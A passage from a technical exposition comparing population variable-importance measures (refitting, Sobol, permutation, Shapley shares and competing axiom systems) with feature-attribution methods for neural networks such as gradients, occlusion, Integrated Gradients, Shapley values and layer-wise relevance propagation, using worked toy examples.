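Every number in the table is a property of the population, computed without training a model. In practice, people don't know $m$, so they substitute a fitted model and replace the expectations with averages over held-out data. To estimate the refitting index, for instance, they train one model with the variable and another without it, then take the difference in held-out loss. The estimate can be wrong because the sample is small or because the fitted models are poor. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* uses the population definition from Williamson and colleagues with a different estimation method, and tests that use neural networks can do the same.

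This distinction helps to diagnose a surprising score. Reyero Lobo and colleagues estimated Shapley shares for the Gaussian example from 10,000 samples and repeated this 100 times. The bystander's score kept coming out above zero. Better estimation wouldn't bring it to zero, because the population value is above zero.

People most often confuse the estimation procedure with the population quantity when they use permutation importance. Breiman described a procedure for a particular kind of model, not a population quantity. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, defined a population version for any fixed model, accurate or not. They take the expected loss when two members of the population swap values of the variable, and divide it by the ordinary expected loss. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling the variable doubles the expected loss, and a ratio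 of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the variable. Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2023), in *A Generalized Variable Importance Metric and it's Estimator*, subtract the two losses rather than dividing them, and use the true $m$ as the model.

Permutation importance depends heavily on the choice of model. Suppose a poor model ignores $X_0$ and predicts $0.6X_1$. Its loss is 0.64, and permuting $X_1$ raises this to 1.36. For this model, $X_1$ therefore has a permutation importance of 0.72, or about 2.1 as a ratio, while $X_0$ has none. This correctly describes the model, but in the population the important variable is $X_0$, not $X_1$. Even models that predict about equally well can differ in how much they rely on a variable. Fisher and colleagues study this Rashomon effect and propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance among all the good models in a class.

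### Shapley's axioms

A reader could reasonably ask for a principle that picks out one index. Shapley offered one in 1953 for a different problem, which was how to divide what a team earns among its members. With variables as the members and $v(S)$ as the earnings of a subset, the axioms are:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full set.
- Symmetry: if two variables add the same amount to every set that contains neither, they get equal shares.
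- Dummy: a variable that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if we add two value functions together, each variable's shares add together too.

Shapley proved that only one formula satisfies all four axioms. They rule out crediting everything to the first input, because that violates symmetry. But they still allow credit for a bystander like $X_1$, which isn't a dummy because adding it to the empty set raises the value by 0.36.

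Verdinelli and Wasserman accept the theorem but doubt that its axioms suit statistics. Most subsets of variables make bad models, and they see no reason to care how an index behaves on those. They also see no reason why importance should add up, particularly when variables interact. Finally, they ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean, whereas a refitting value is the increase in prediction error when we drop the variable. This last complaint seems overstated, since a Shapley value is a variable's average gain over random orders of adding the variables, but few people have a practical question that this average answers.

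### The axioms of Verdinelli and Wasserman

Their own axioms start from the idea that correlation between the inputs shouldn't affect importance:

- Functional dependence: the index is zero if and only if $m$ doesn't depend on $X_j$.
- Correlation-free: the index can depend on how $X_j$ is distributed and on how the other variables are distributed, but not on how $X_j$ is related to them.
- Linear agreement: in a linear model, the index equals $\beta_j^2$.

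In the Gaussian example these axioms require scores of 1 and 0. The Shapley shares fail on both variables. Refitting is right about $X_1$, but it gives $X_0$ only 0.64, because the presence of $X_1$ makes $X_0$ easier to replace. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this correlation distortion. In a linear model the refitting index equals $\beta_j^2$ times the variance of $X_j$ that the other variables can't predict, so they divide by that variance:

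$$\frac{E[(m(X) - m_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2]}{E[(X_j - E[X_j \mid X_{-j}])^2]}$$

For $X_0$ this is 0.64 / 0.64 = 1, as the axioms require. The correction is exact only for linear models. A more thorough version computes what the refitting index would be if $X_j$ were independent of the other variables, and it satisfies all three axioms. But it depends on predictions for combinations of values that rarely occur, where there is little data to fit the model. In one of their simulations, the outcome was $5W$ plus noise and another input was close to $3W^2$, so most combinations of the two inputs were practically impossible, and the thorough version's estimate was much too low. They call the correction for correlation "a Faustian bargain" and recommend the simpler ratio.

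### The minimal axiom

Reyero Lobo and colleagues doubt that everyone should want a correlation-free index. In their example, the number of rooms in a house and its floor area overlap as predictors of its price. An analyst who wants to know what each contributes uniquely should discount both for the overlap. So they propose a single requirement that leaves such choices open:

$$\psi_j = 0 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j}$$

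Under the axiom, a variable has zero importance if and only if it is independent of the outcome given the other variables. Variable selection, a neighboring branch of statistics, tries to find the variables that fail this condition, so statisticians can use its tests with any index that satisfies the axiom. Refitting, the total Sobol index and permutation satisfy it, and so does the squared coefficient when a linear model is correct. Marginal $R^2$ and the Shapley share violate it in cases like $X_1$.

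Permutation is a surprising member of that list because textbooks often describe it as a measure of marginal association, on the grounds that it breaks the link between a variable and everything else. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that the best predictor doesn't use any variable that adds nothing to the rest, so permuting such a variable can't hurt its predictions. The coin example supports them, because permuting either variable there makes the prediction wrong half of the time even though neither has any marginal association with the outcome. The argument holds for the true $m$, but it holds for a fitted model only to the extent that the model has learned to ignore variables that add nothing, which the poor model $0.6X_1$ has not.

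One condition of the axiom is that no variable is an exact function of the others. If $X_1$ were a perfect copy of $X_0$, refitting would give both zero importance, although one of them is needed. The permutation index would have no definite value, since $X_0$, $X_1$ and their average would all be perfect predictors. The index for $X_0$ would be 2, 0 or 0.5, depending on which predictor we had chosen.

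The equivalence between adding nothing to the prediction and being independent of the outcome also needs an assumption, such as noise that is unrelated to the inputs. Suppose $X_1$ sets the average outcome and $X_2$ sets only the spread around it. Then $X_2$ isn't independent of $Y$, but it has no effect on $m$, so every index based on squared error gives it zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept this, arguing that a model that predicts averages can't detect that kind of importance. But $X_2$ could be the variable that matters to a doctor worried about rare bad outcomes.

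### One quantity behind three procedures

The refitting drop and the total Sobol index agree in the table because they are always equal under squared error. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove this as part of a longer list of equivalences, which covers three procedures that many authors treat as incomparable:

- Refitting trains a new model without $X_j$.
- Marginalizing keeps the original model and averages its predictions over the values that $X_j$ could take, given the other variables.
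- Conditional perturbation keeps the original model and replaces $X_j$ with one random value drawn from its distribution given the other variables.

With the true $m$, all three lead to $E[\text{Var}(m(X) \mid X_{-j})]$. The proof is short:

1. The error without $X_j$ is $Y - m_{-j} = (Y - m) + (m - m_{-j})$. When we square this and take the average, the cross term vanishes, because $Y - m$ averages zero for any given inputs. The refitting drop is therefore $E[(m - m_{-j})^2]$.
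2. The best predictor without $X_j$ is the average of $m$ over $X_j$ given the rest, so $m_{-j} = E[m(X) \mid X_{-j}]$. Marginalizing produces the same function as refitting. The average squared distance between $m$ and this function is, by definition, the expected conditional variance of $m$.
3. In conditional perturbation, the real value of $X_j$ and its replacement are two independent draws from the same conditional distribution. The average squared difference between two such draws is twice the variance, so the loss rises by twice the index, and halving it gives the index.

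In the Gaussian example, we would replace $X_0$ with a draw that has mean $0.6X_1$ and variance 0.64. The loss rises by 1.28, half of which is 0.64. Ordinary permutation ignores $X_1$ when it draws the replacement, and the loss rises by 2, half of which is 1. For linear functions, the permutation value is exactly twice the refitting value only when the inputs are uncorrelated, although Khan and colleagues describe this as true of linear functions in general. In this example, the permutation value of 2 is more than three times the refitting value of 0.64.

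The theorem as printed begins with a different expression, $E[\text{Var}(Y \mid X_{-j})]$, which includes the noise variance. The two expressions are equal when there is no noise. If the outcome were $X_0$ plus independent noise with variance 1, the printed expression would give 1.64 for $X_0$ and 1 for $X_1$, even though $X_1$ plays no part in generating the outcome and its score is entirely noise variance. The proof in the paper's appendix ends with $m$ in place of $Y$, as does Verdinelli and Wasserman's version.

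Reyero Lobo and colleagues use the theorem to dispute a claim by Molnar, who wrote a textbook on interpretable machine learning. Molnar holds that refitting can't be compared with methods that keep one model, because retraining shifts the subject from that model to the learning algorithm. Both positions are defensible, because one concerns the population and the other a particular fitted model. The procedures have the same target in the population, and they gave similar values and rankings on a bike-sharing data set, though the results from refitting varied more. They can differ sharply for a particular fitted model.

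Conditional perturbation of $X_1$ doesn't change the loss of the poor model $0.6X_1$, because the replacement has the same relationship to $X_0$, and so to $Y$, as the real value had. $X_1$ therefore correctly gets zero importance, whereas ordinary permutation gave it 0.72. Reyero Lobo and colleagues call this double robustness, meaning that an irrelevant variable gets zero if either the predictive model or the conditional distribution is right. It doesn't help with relevant variables such as $X_0$, which also gets zero here because the model never used it.

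### The case for Shapley shares

The best argument for Shapley shares comes from variables that carry shared information. Suppose the outcome is $X_0 + X_1$ and the two variables have a correlation of 0.99. Either variable alone explains 99.5% of the variance. Dropping either one lowers $R^2$ by only half a percentage point, so someone relying on the refitting scores could drop both and lose all the explained variance. The Shapley shares are 50% each. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, make this case for hospital administrators deciding which measurements to collect. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) gives the same reason for its choice of index, and adds that the shares also divide the contributions of interactions between variables.

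Owen and Prieur give further reasons to use a variable's Shapley share of explained variance. The share is never negative, unlike some older measures that extend Sobol's approach to handle correlated inputs. It doesn't change if we rescale a variable or transform it in any other reversible way. Two variables that determine each other exactly always get equal shares, which seems right when either could stand in for the other. The share also exists when some combinations of values can't occur, as in their example of predicting a sea turtle's weight from whether it is male and whether it is carrying eggs.

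They also derive the bystander's share, half the squared correlation, and treat it as an ordinary property of the index. Reyero Lobo and colleagues treat the same fact as a false discovery. The two groups agree on the calculation but disagree about whether a variable should get credit for information that another variable also has.

For near-copies, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest dropping correlated variables as a group, which keeps the clear meaning of refitting. Dropping both variables in the example above lowers $R^2$ by the full 100%. This works if the analyst knows which variables belong together. Shapley shares don't require the analyst to group variables, but copies dilute them. If $X_0$ alone determines the outcome and the data contain nine exact copies of it, its share falls from 100% to 10%, and a reader could conclude that nothing in the data matters much.

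Shapley shares also take a lot of computation. The 33 measurements in the Danish sepsis network have about 8.6 billion subsets, each of which needs its own best predictor. Williamson and Feng showed that a random sample of subsets is enough if its size grows in proportion to the number of observations, but this can still mean fitting thousands of models. One popular shortcut keeps a single model and fills in the missing variables with values drawn independently of the known ones. Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that this also changes the quantity being estimated. In the Gaussian example, the shares become 1 and 0, with 0 for the bystander. Two analysts can therefore report different "Shapley values" for $X_1$ without either having made a mistake.

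The useful number depends on which other variables will be available. A hospital gains nothing from $X_1$ if it already measures $X_0$, and gains 0.36 if it can't measure $X_0$. The Shapley share of 0.18 is the expected gain if the two situations are equally likely.

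## Attributing an output to inputs: gradients, paths and Shapley values

Shapley's formula can also divide a single prediction among its inputs, as can several simpler methods. The toy network $f(x_1, x_2) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2)$ outputs 7 at (3, 1). Depending on the method, $x_1$ gets 3, 4 or 5 of this output, and either input can rank as the larger contributor. All three numbers are calculated correctly, but they differ because the methods compare the output with different things.

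### Sensitivity and contribution

Sensitivity is the rate at which the output would change if an input changed slightly. Contribution is the part of the output that an input accounts for.

The gradient, $\partial f / \partial x_i$, measures how sensitive the output is to each input. At (3, 1) both hidden units are active, so near this point the network computes $2(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - 2x_2) = x_1 + 4x_2$, and the gradient is (1, 4). These slopes don't split the output of 7 between the inputs, and like regression coefficients they depend on the units in which the inputs are measured.

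Multiplying each slope by the input's value removes the dependence on units. This is gradient times input:

$$x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

At (3, 1) this gives the scores of 3 and 4 from earlier. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, say that an input makes a large contribution only if it differs from a reference value and the output is sensitive to it. Here the reference value is zero, so an input of zero gets a score of zero, however steep its slope.

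Koenen and Wright derive gradient times input from a Taylor expansion. The method replaces the network with the linear function that matches it near the actual input, then follows that function back to zero. This is only an approximation for most networks, but it is exact for the toy network. The toy network has no biases, so doubling both inputs doubles every hidden unit and the output. The slopes are the same along the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), so the scores add up to the output. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list gradient times input scores as adding up to the output only for linear models, which is too strict, since they also do so here.

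The method can fail badly when the network has biases. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the one-input network $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$, both the gradient and gradient times input are therefore zero, even though $x$ is the only input.

### Occlusion

Occlusion avoids slopes. It replaces one input with a baseline value $x'_i$, usually zero, and records how much the output falls:

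$$f(x) - f(x'_i, x_{-i})$$

Without $x_1$, the toy network gives $f(0, 1) = 2 \times 1 - 0 = 2$, so $x_1$ gets 7 − 2 = 5. Without $x_2$, it gives $f(3, 0) = 2 \times 3 - 3 = 3$, so $x_2$ gets 7 − 3 = 4. The scores add up to 9.

The extra 2 comes from an interaction. Alone, $x_1$ produces an output of 3 and $x_2$ produces 2, so the remaining 2 of the 7 appears only when both inputs are present. Removing either input removes that 2 as well, so occlusion counts it twice.

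Occlusion can also give inputs too little credit. Suppose a network computes the smaller of 1 and $x_1 + x_2$, and both inputs are 1. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if we set either input to 0, so occlusion gives both an attribution of zero.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to fix the problem with flat regions. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$, averages each slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the input has moved:

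$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\, dt$$

In the one-input example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so $x$ gets a score of 1, the full change in the output. For the toy network with a baseline of (0, 0), the points on the line are $(3t, t)$. The weighted sums into the hidden units are $4t$ and $t$. Both are positive, so the slopes stay at 1 and 4. The scores are 3 and 4, the same as for gradient times input.

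Integrated Gradients is complete, which means that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Over a very short step, the change in output is the sum of each input's slope times its movement. Adding up these changes along the path from the baseline $x'$ to $x$ gives the whole difference, and each input's score is the total of its own terms.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend checking the total against that value. They also used the method to find a design fault in a network that screened molecules for drug activity. Atoms bonded to different neighbors got identical scores, which led them to discover that the network wasn't properly combining information about atoms and pairs of atoms.

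### The Shapley value of a single prediction

The Shapley value starts from the baseline and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time. An input's score is the average change in the output when we switch it on, over all possible orders. The formula is the same as for shares of explained variance, but $v(S)$ is now an output of the network:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}})$$

The inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the others, $\bar{S}$, have their baseline values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version Baseline Shapley. The toy network has two orders:

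1. If $x_1$ comes first, the output goes from 0 to $f(3, 0) = 3$ and then to 7, so $x_1$ adds 3 and $x_2$ adds 4.
2. If $x_2$ comes first, the output goes from 0 to $f(0, 1) = 2$ and then to 7, so $x_2$ adds 2 and $x_1$ adds 5.

The averages are 4 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$. Each input gets what it produces alone, plus half of the extra 2 that they produce together.

With many inputs, there are too many orders to go through. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, includes several shortcuts. Kernel SHAP switches random sets of inputs on and off, records the outputs, and fits a linear model with one coefficient per input. The linear model must match the network's output when all inputs are on and when all are off, so for the toy network the coefficients must add up to 7. The outputs with a single input on are 3 and 2. Kernel SHAP gives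 these two cases equal weight, so the best fit overshoots both by 1, and the coefficients are 4 and 3, which are the Shapley values.

| Method (zero baseline) | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum | Complete for every network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1 | 4 | not meaningful | no |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 4 | 7 | no |
| Occlusion | 5 | 4 | 9 | no |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 4 | 7 | yes |
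| Shapley value | 4 | 3 | 7 | yes |

### Why the two complete methods disagree

Integrated Gradients ranks $x_2$ first, while the Shapley value ranks $x_1$ first. Both methods are linear, so we can apply them to each hidden unit separately and add the results. The term $2h_1$ contributes 8 to the output, and both methods assign 6 of it to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$. The methods differ only on the term $-h_2$, which contributes −1. Integrated Gradients assigns −3 to $x_1$ and +2 to $x_2$, while the Shapley value assigns −2 to $x_1$ and +1 to $x_2$.

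Switching on $x_1$ and then $x_2$ follows the path from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 1). The unit $h_2$ is active along this whole path, as it is on the straight line, so $x_1$ again gets 3 and $x_2$ gets 4. Switching on $x_2$ first follows a path through (0, 1). On that path $h_2$ is off until $x_1$ passes 2, and while it is off the slopes are 2 and 2 instead of 1 and 4. This order gives 5 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$, so the averages over the two orders are 4 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives a different result because its straight-line path does not enter the region where $h_2$ is off.

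Sundararajan and Najmi describe the general case as a cube with the baseline at one corner and the input at the opposite corner. The Shapley value averages over routes along the edges, and Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal. They also show that if we cut each input's change into many small pieces, shuffle the pieces of all the inputs together and compute Shapley values for the pieces, the result approaches Integrated Gradients for a smooth function.

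Neither route is obviously the right one. If a network computes the smaller of two inputs, and these are 1 and 3, then Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that is 1, because only that input affects the output along the diagonal. The Shapley value gives each input half, because the output stays at zero until both are on. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". (For inputs of 5 and 1, Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own formula gives a half each.)

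For an image with 10,000 pixels, following even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, while Integrated Gradients takes at most a few hundred. The edge routes also pass through mixtures of input and baseline that may not resemble anything in the training data.

### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because no experiment they could think of distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network, or from the side effects of disturbing the input. They use completeness and Shapley's dummy, linearity and symmetry axioms, applied to the network itself and not to a value function. A dummy is now a variable that the function doesn't depend on, and symmetry covers only variables that have equal values in both the input and the baseline. They add two more axioms:

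- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one variable and give different outputs, that variable gets a nonzero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, whatever their weights.

All five methods in the table satisfy dummy, linearity, symmetry and implementation invariance. Methods that pass credit back layer by layer, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, can violate implementation invariance. The gradient and gradient times input violate sensitivity, as the flat example showed, but the other three satisfy it.

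The axioms rule out many methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, consider methods that are complete and linear, satisfy dummy, and give no negative scores when moving any input from its baseline value toward its actual value never lowers the output. Under some technical conditions, every such method averages the attributions from paths on which no input reverses direction. For the toy network at (3, 1), any such path credits $x_1$ with between 3 and 5 of the total of 7, and $x_2$ with the rest. The axioms therefore exclude the rule that credits everything to the first input, but they allow Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value and anything between them.

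"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) argued that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that satisfies symmetry. Later work found others, whose paths are straight when two inputs have equal values and bend when they don't. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restore uniqueness by also requiring that the scores stay the same when we convert an input, its baseline and the network to different units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

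Lundberg and Lee claimed that the Shapley value follows from three properties without a separate symmetry axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi refuted this by switching inputs on in one fixed order, a method that satisfies all three properties but gives scores different from the Shapley values. For the toy network, always starting with $x_1$ gives scores of 3 and 4. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) explicitly requires equal treatment of the inputs, but Sarpong and Commey still state the theorem without this requirement.

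Choosing between the two complete methods takes a further axiom, and the candidates conflict:

- Proportionality favors Integrated Gradients. If the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each input's credit has to be proportional to its size. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients divides the 216 into 180 and 36, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.
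- Demand monotonicity favors the Shapley value. If raising an input never lowers the output, then raising it shouldn't lower its own score. Suppose again that a network computes the smaller of two inputs, and $x_2$ is 1. When $x_1$ rises from 0.9 to 1.1, its Integrated Gradients score drops from 0.9 to 0, while its Shapley value rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

Proportionality comes from dividing the returns on an investment, where everyone puts in dollars. It has less appeal for inputs such as a patient's breathing rate and albumin, which nobody would add together, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems more sensible for sharing costs than for attribution. They also compare the methods on $x_1^{100} x_2$ at (2, 2), where Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the credit and the Shapley value divides it equally. They call the equal split naive, but it is defensible too, because setting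 either input to zero removes the whole output. They conclude that there is probably no single best method, which seems right.

The axioms also don't specify what a score of zero means for an input that the network uses. *Null importance* points out that an input's contributions to different sets can cancel. For example, $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1), each input adds 1 if we switch it on first and subtracts 1 if we switch it on second, so both Shapley values are zero. Integrated Gradients also gives both inputs zero. But changing either input to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, so occlusion gives each input −1, as does the gradient.

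### The baseline

Every score above except the gradient depends on a comparison with zero. Suppose we instead use the average patient, (2, 2), as the baseline. The output there is 8, so the difference to divide among the inputs is 7 − 8 = −1.

For Integrated Gradients, the points on the line are now $(2 + t, 2 - t)$. The sum into $h_1$ is always 4, and the sum into $h_2$ is $3t - 2$, so $h_2$ is off for the first two thirds of the line and on for the last third. The average slope is (2 × 2 + 1) / 3 = 5/3 for $x_1$ and (2 × 2 + 4) / 3 = 8/3 for $x_2$. Since $x_1$ rises by 1 and $x_2$ falls by 1, the scores are about 1.67 and −2.67.

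To compute the Shapley values, we need $f(3, 2) = 10$ and $f(2, 1) = 6$. Switching on $x_1$ adds 2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. Switching on $x_2$ subtracts 2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −2.5.

| Method | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (2, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 and 4 | 1.67 and −2.67 |
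| Shapley value | 4 and 3 | 1.5 and −2.5 |
| Occlusion | 5 and 4 | 1 and −3 |

The network and the input are the same, but the score for $x_2$ has changed sign. Both signs are right, because a value of 1 raises the output compared with having no $x_2$ and lowers it compared with the average patient. With this baseline, approximating the integral by the slopes at only two points, $t = 0.5$ and $t = 1$, gives scores of 1.5 and −3. They add up to −1.5 instead of −1, so two steps are too few.

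Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero, such as a black image. For a table of measurements, zero is often a poor choice. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that an all-zero baseline gives odd results in a linear model with height, weight and gender as inputs, because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. With the average as the baseline, the score for gender no longer depends on how gender is encoded. But *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that a physical system may never reach its mean state. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that data tables rarely have a neutral reference point.

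The output at the baseline also matters. Suppose a sepsis network gives an all-zero baseline a score of 0, which the standard formula converts to a probability of 50%. For a patient with a 76.2% risk, complete attributions then divide only the 26.2 percentage points above 50%, so a doctor would be mistaken to read them as shares of the whole risk.

A common way to make the scores less dependent on any one baseline is to average over many. Expected Gradients draws baselines from the data and averages the Integrated Gradients scores. *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful scores than a baseline of zero. Someone still has to choose which baselines to include, such as all patients or only healthy ones. Other variants keep one baseline and change the path from it to the input. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable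 Feature Attribution* (2026) lists methods that gradually blur an image or choose points where the gradient is small.

Tests that remove pixels can't settle which baseline is best, because they must replace those pixels with something and so need a baseline of their own. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored Integrated Gradients on 500 images by how much the output changed as the highest-ranked pixels were added or removed. The score was 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average color and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the test's choice of replacement can determine which attribution method scores best, even for a linear model. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are optimal if the test replaces pixels with zeros, but the plain gradient is optimal if it replaces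 them with random noise.

A better way to choose a baseline is to start from the comparison someone wants. For the refused loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that keeps the applicant's own values for inputs that can't be changed, such as age. Age then gets a score of zero, and the difference in output between the applicant and the baseline is divided among the other inputs.

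### Filling in an absent input

A fixed baseline is one way to represent an input that is absent. The alternative is to average the output over values taken from data, and there are two common ways to do so:

- A marginal value function draws the absent inputs from the whole data set, whatever the known inputs are. Many authors call it interventional.
- A conditional value function draws them only from cases that match the known inputs.

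Suppose the data contain just two patients, (3, 1) and (0, 0), with outputs of 7 and 0. The average output is 3.5, so the difference to divide between the first patient's inputs is 7 − 3.5 = 3.5. If we know only that $x_1$ is 3, marginal filling averages $f(3, 1) = 7$ and $f(3, 0) = 3$ to give 5. If we know only that $x_2$ is 1, it averages $f(3, 1) = 7$ and $f(0, 1) = 2$ to give 4.5. The Shapley values are then 2 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$.

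With conditional filling, $x_1 = 3$ alone identifies the patient, so the value is 7. The same is true of $x_2 = 1$, so each input gets 1.75.

That equal split does not depend on the network's weights. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if none of a patient's values occurs elsewhere in the data, conditional filling from the raw data always gives every input the same score. This is a realistic problem because precise measurements rarely repeat. They fitted a linear model to data on 442 people with diabetes, and although it used only three of the ten inputs, adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would give all ten identical scores. Analysts can avoid this by averaging over similar patients instead of exact matches, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

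Marginal filling doesn't have this problem, and it gives zero to inputs that the model doesn't use. But it runs the network on combinations such as (3, 0), which neither patient has, and such combinations are common when inputs are correlated. The axioms don't determine which filling method to use, because Shapley's theorem applies to any $v$ the analyst supplies.

### Reporting the choices

Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy defines an attribution method by how it represents absent inputs, its baseline, its route, how it perturbs the input and, for methods that work backwards through the layers, its rule for passing credit down. They propose a ten-item checklist for every study to report, including the exact output being explained, what counts as one input, the baseline, how absent inputs are filled in, and the route or sampling method. For tabular data, they recommend marginal filling as the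 default, at least for tree-based models.

They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They think such disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same baseline, path and other choices.

If a network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then every path from a given baseline gives the same scores, so Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value and occlusion all agree. If they disagree when calculated accurately from the same fixed baseline, the output can't be such a sum. For the toy network, the scores of (3, 4) and (4, 3) are enough to show that the effect of one input depends on the other, without looking at the weights.

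## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the output back through the hidden units, so its scores, unlike gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, can depend on how the network computes that output.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to show which pixels led a classifier to label an image as, for example, a cat. The method assigns every unit a number called its relevance, starting with the output, whose relevance is its own value. Each unit divides its relevance among the units or inputs that feed into it, and each of those adds up the shares it receives. If no relevance is lost along the way, the inputs' relevances add up to the output. But this condition would also hold if the first input received all the relevance,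 so a user also needs a rule for setting the shares.

### The basic rule

The basic rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed in the forward pass. Let $a_i$ be the value of unit $i$ after its ReLU, and let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer. The contribution of $i$ to $j$ is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and $z_j$ is the sum of all the contributions to $j$ plus its bias. Unit $j$ then passes this much relevance to unit $i$:

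$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

The relevance $R_i$ is the sum of these messages over all $j$. For the toy network $f(x_1, x_2) = 2h_1 - h_2$ at (3, 1), where $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 4$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2) = 1$, the backward pass goes like this:

1. The output is 7, so its relevance is 7.
2. The output is the sum of 8 from $h_1$ and −1 from $h_2$. So $h_1$ gets 8/7 of the relevance, which is 8, and $h_2$ gets −1.
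3. The sum into $h_1$ is 3 + 1, so $h_1$ passes three quarters of its 8 to $x_1$ and one quarter to $x_2$. That is 6 and 2.
4. The sum into $h_2$ is 3 − 2 = 1, so $h_2$ passes 3/1 of its −1 to $x_1$ and −2/1 of it to $x_2$. That is −3 and +2.
5. The totals are 3 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$.

In step 4, $x_2$ receives positive relevance because it reduces the activation of a unit that lowers the output. A bias would absorb some of the relevance. For instance, if a unit's inputs contribute 3 and its bias contributes 1, the unit passes only three quarters of its relevance down to its inputs.

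### The basic rule is gradient times input

Gradient times input also gives 3 and 4 at this point. This isn't a coincidence. In any ReLU network, the relevance of every unit under the basic rule is its value times the slope of the output with respect to it, $R_j = a_j \, \partial f / \partial a_j$. To prove this, we start at the output and work down:

1. At the output, the relevance is $f$ and the slope of $f$ with respect to itself is 1, so the claim holds.
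2. Suppose the claim holds for every unit $j$ in some layer. If $j$ is active, its ReLU leaves the sum unchanged, so $a_j = z_j$. These two cancel in the basic rule, and $j$ passes $a_i w_{ij} \, \partial f / \partial a_j$ to unit $i$. If $j$ is inactive, $a_j$ is zero, so it has no relevance to pass on.
3. Adding up the messages gives $R_i = a_i \sum_{j \text{ active}} w_{ij} \, \partial f / \partial a_j$. By the chain rule, this sum is $\partial f / \partial a_i$, because a small change in $a_i$ changes each active unit by $w_{ij}$ times as much and doesn't affect the inactive ones. So the claim holds one layer further down.
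4. Repeating this down to the inputs gives $x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$.

Without biases, the scores also add up to the output. With biases, the proof still works because $z_j$ includes them, but the biases receive part of the output. In the earlier one-input example, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the bias receives all of it.

### Epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta

LRP gives new answers only with other rules. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$:

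$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

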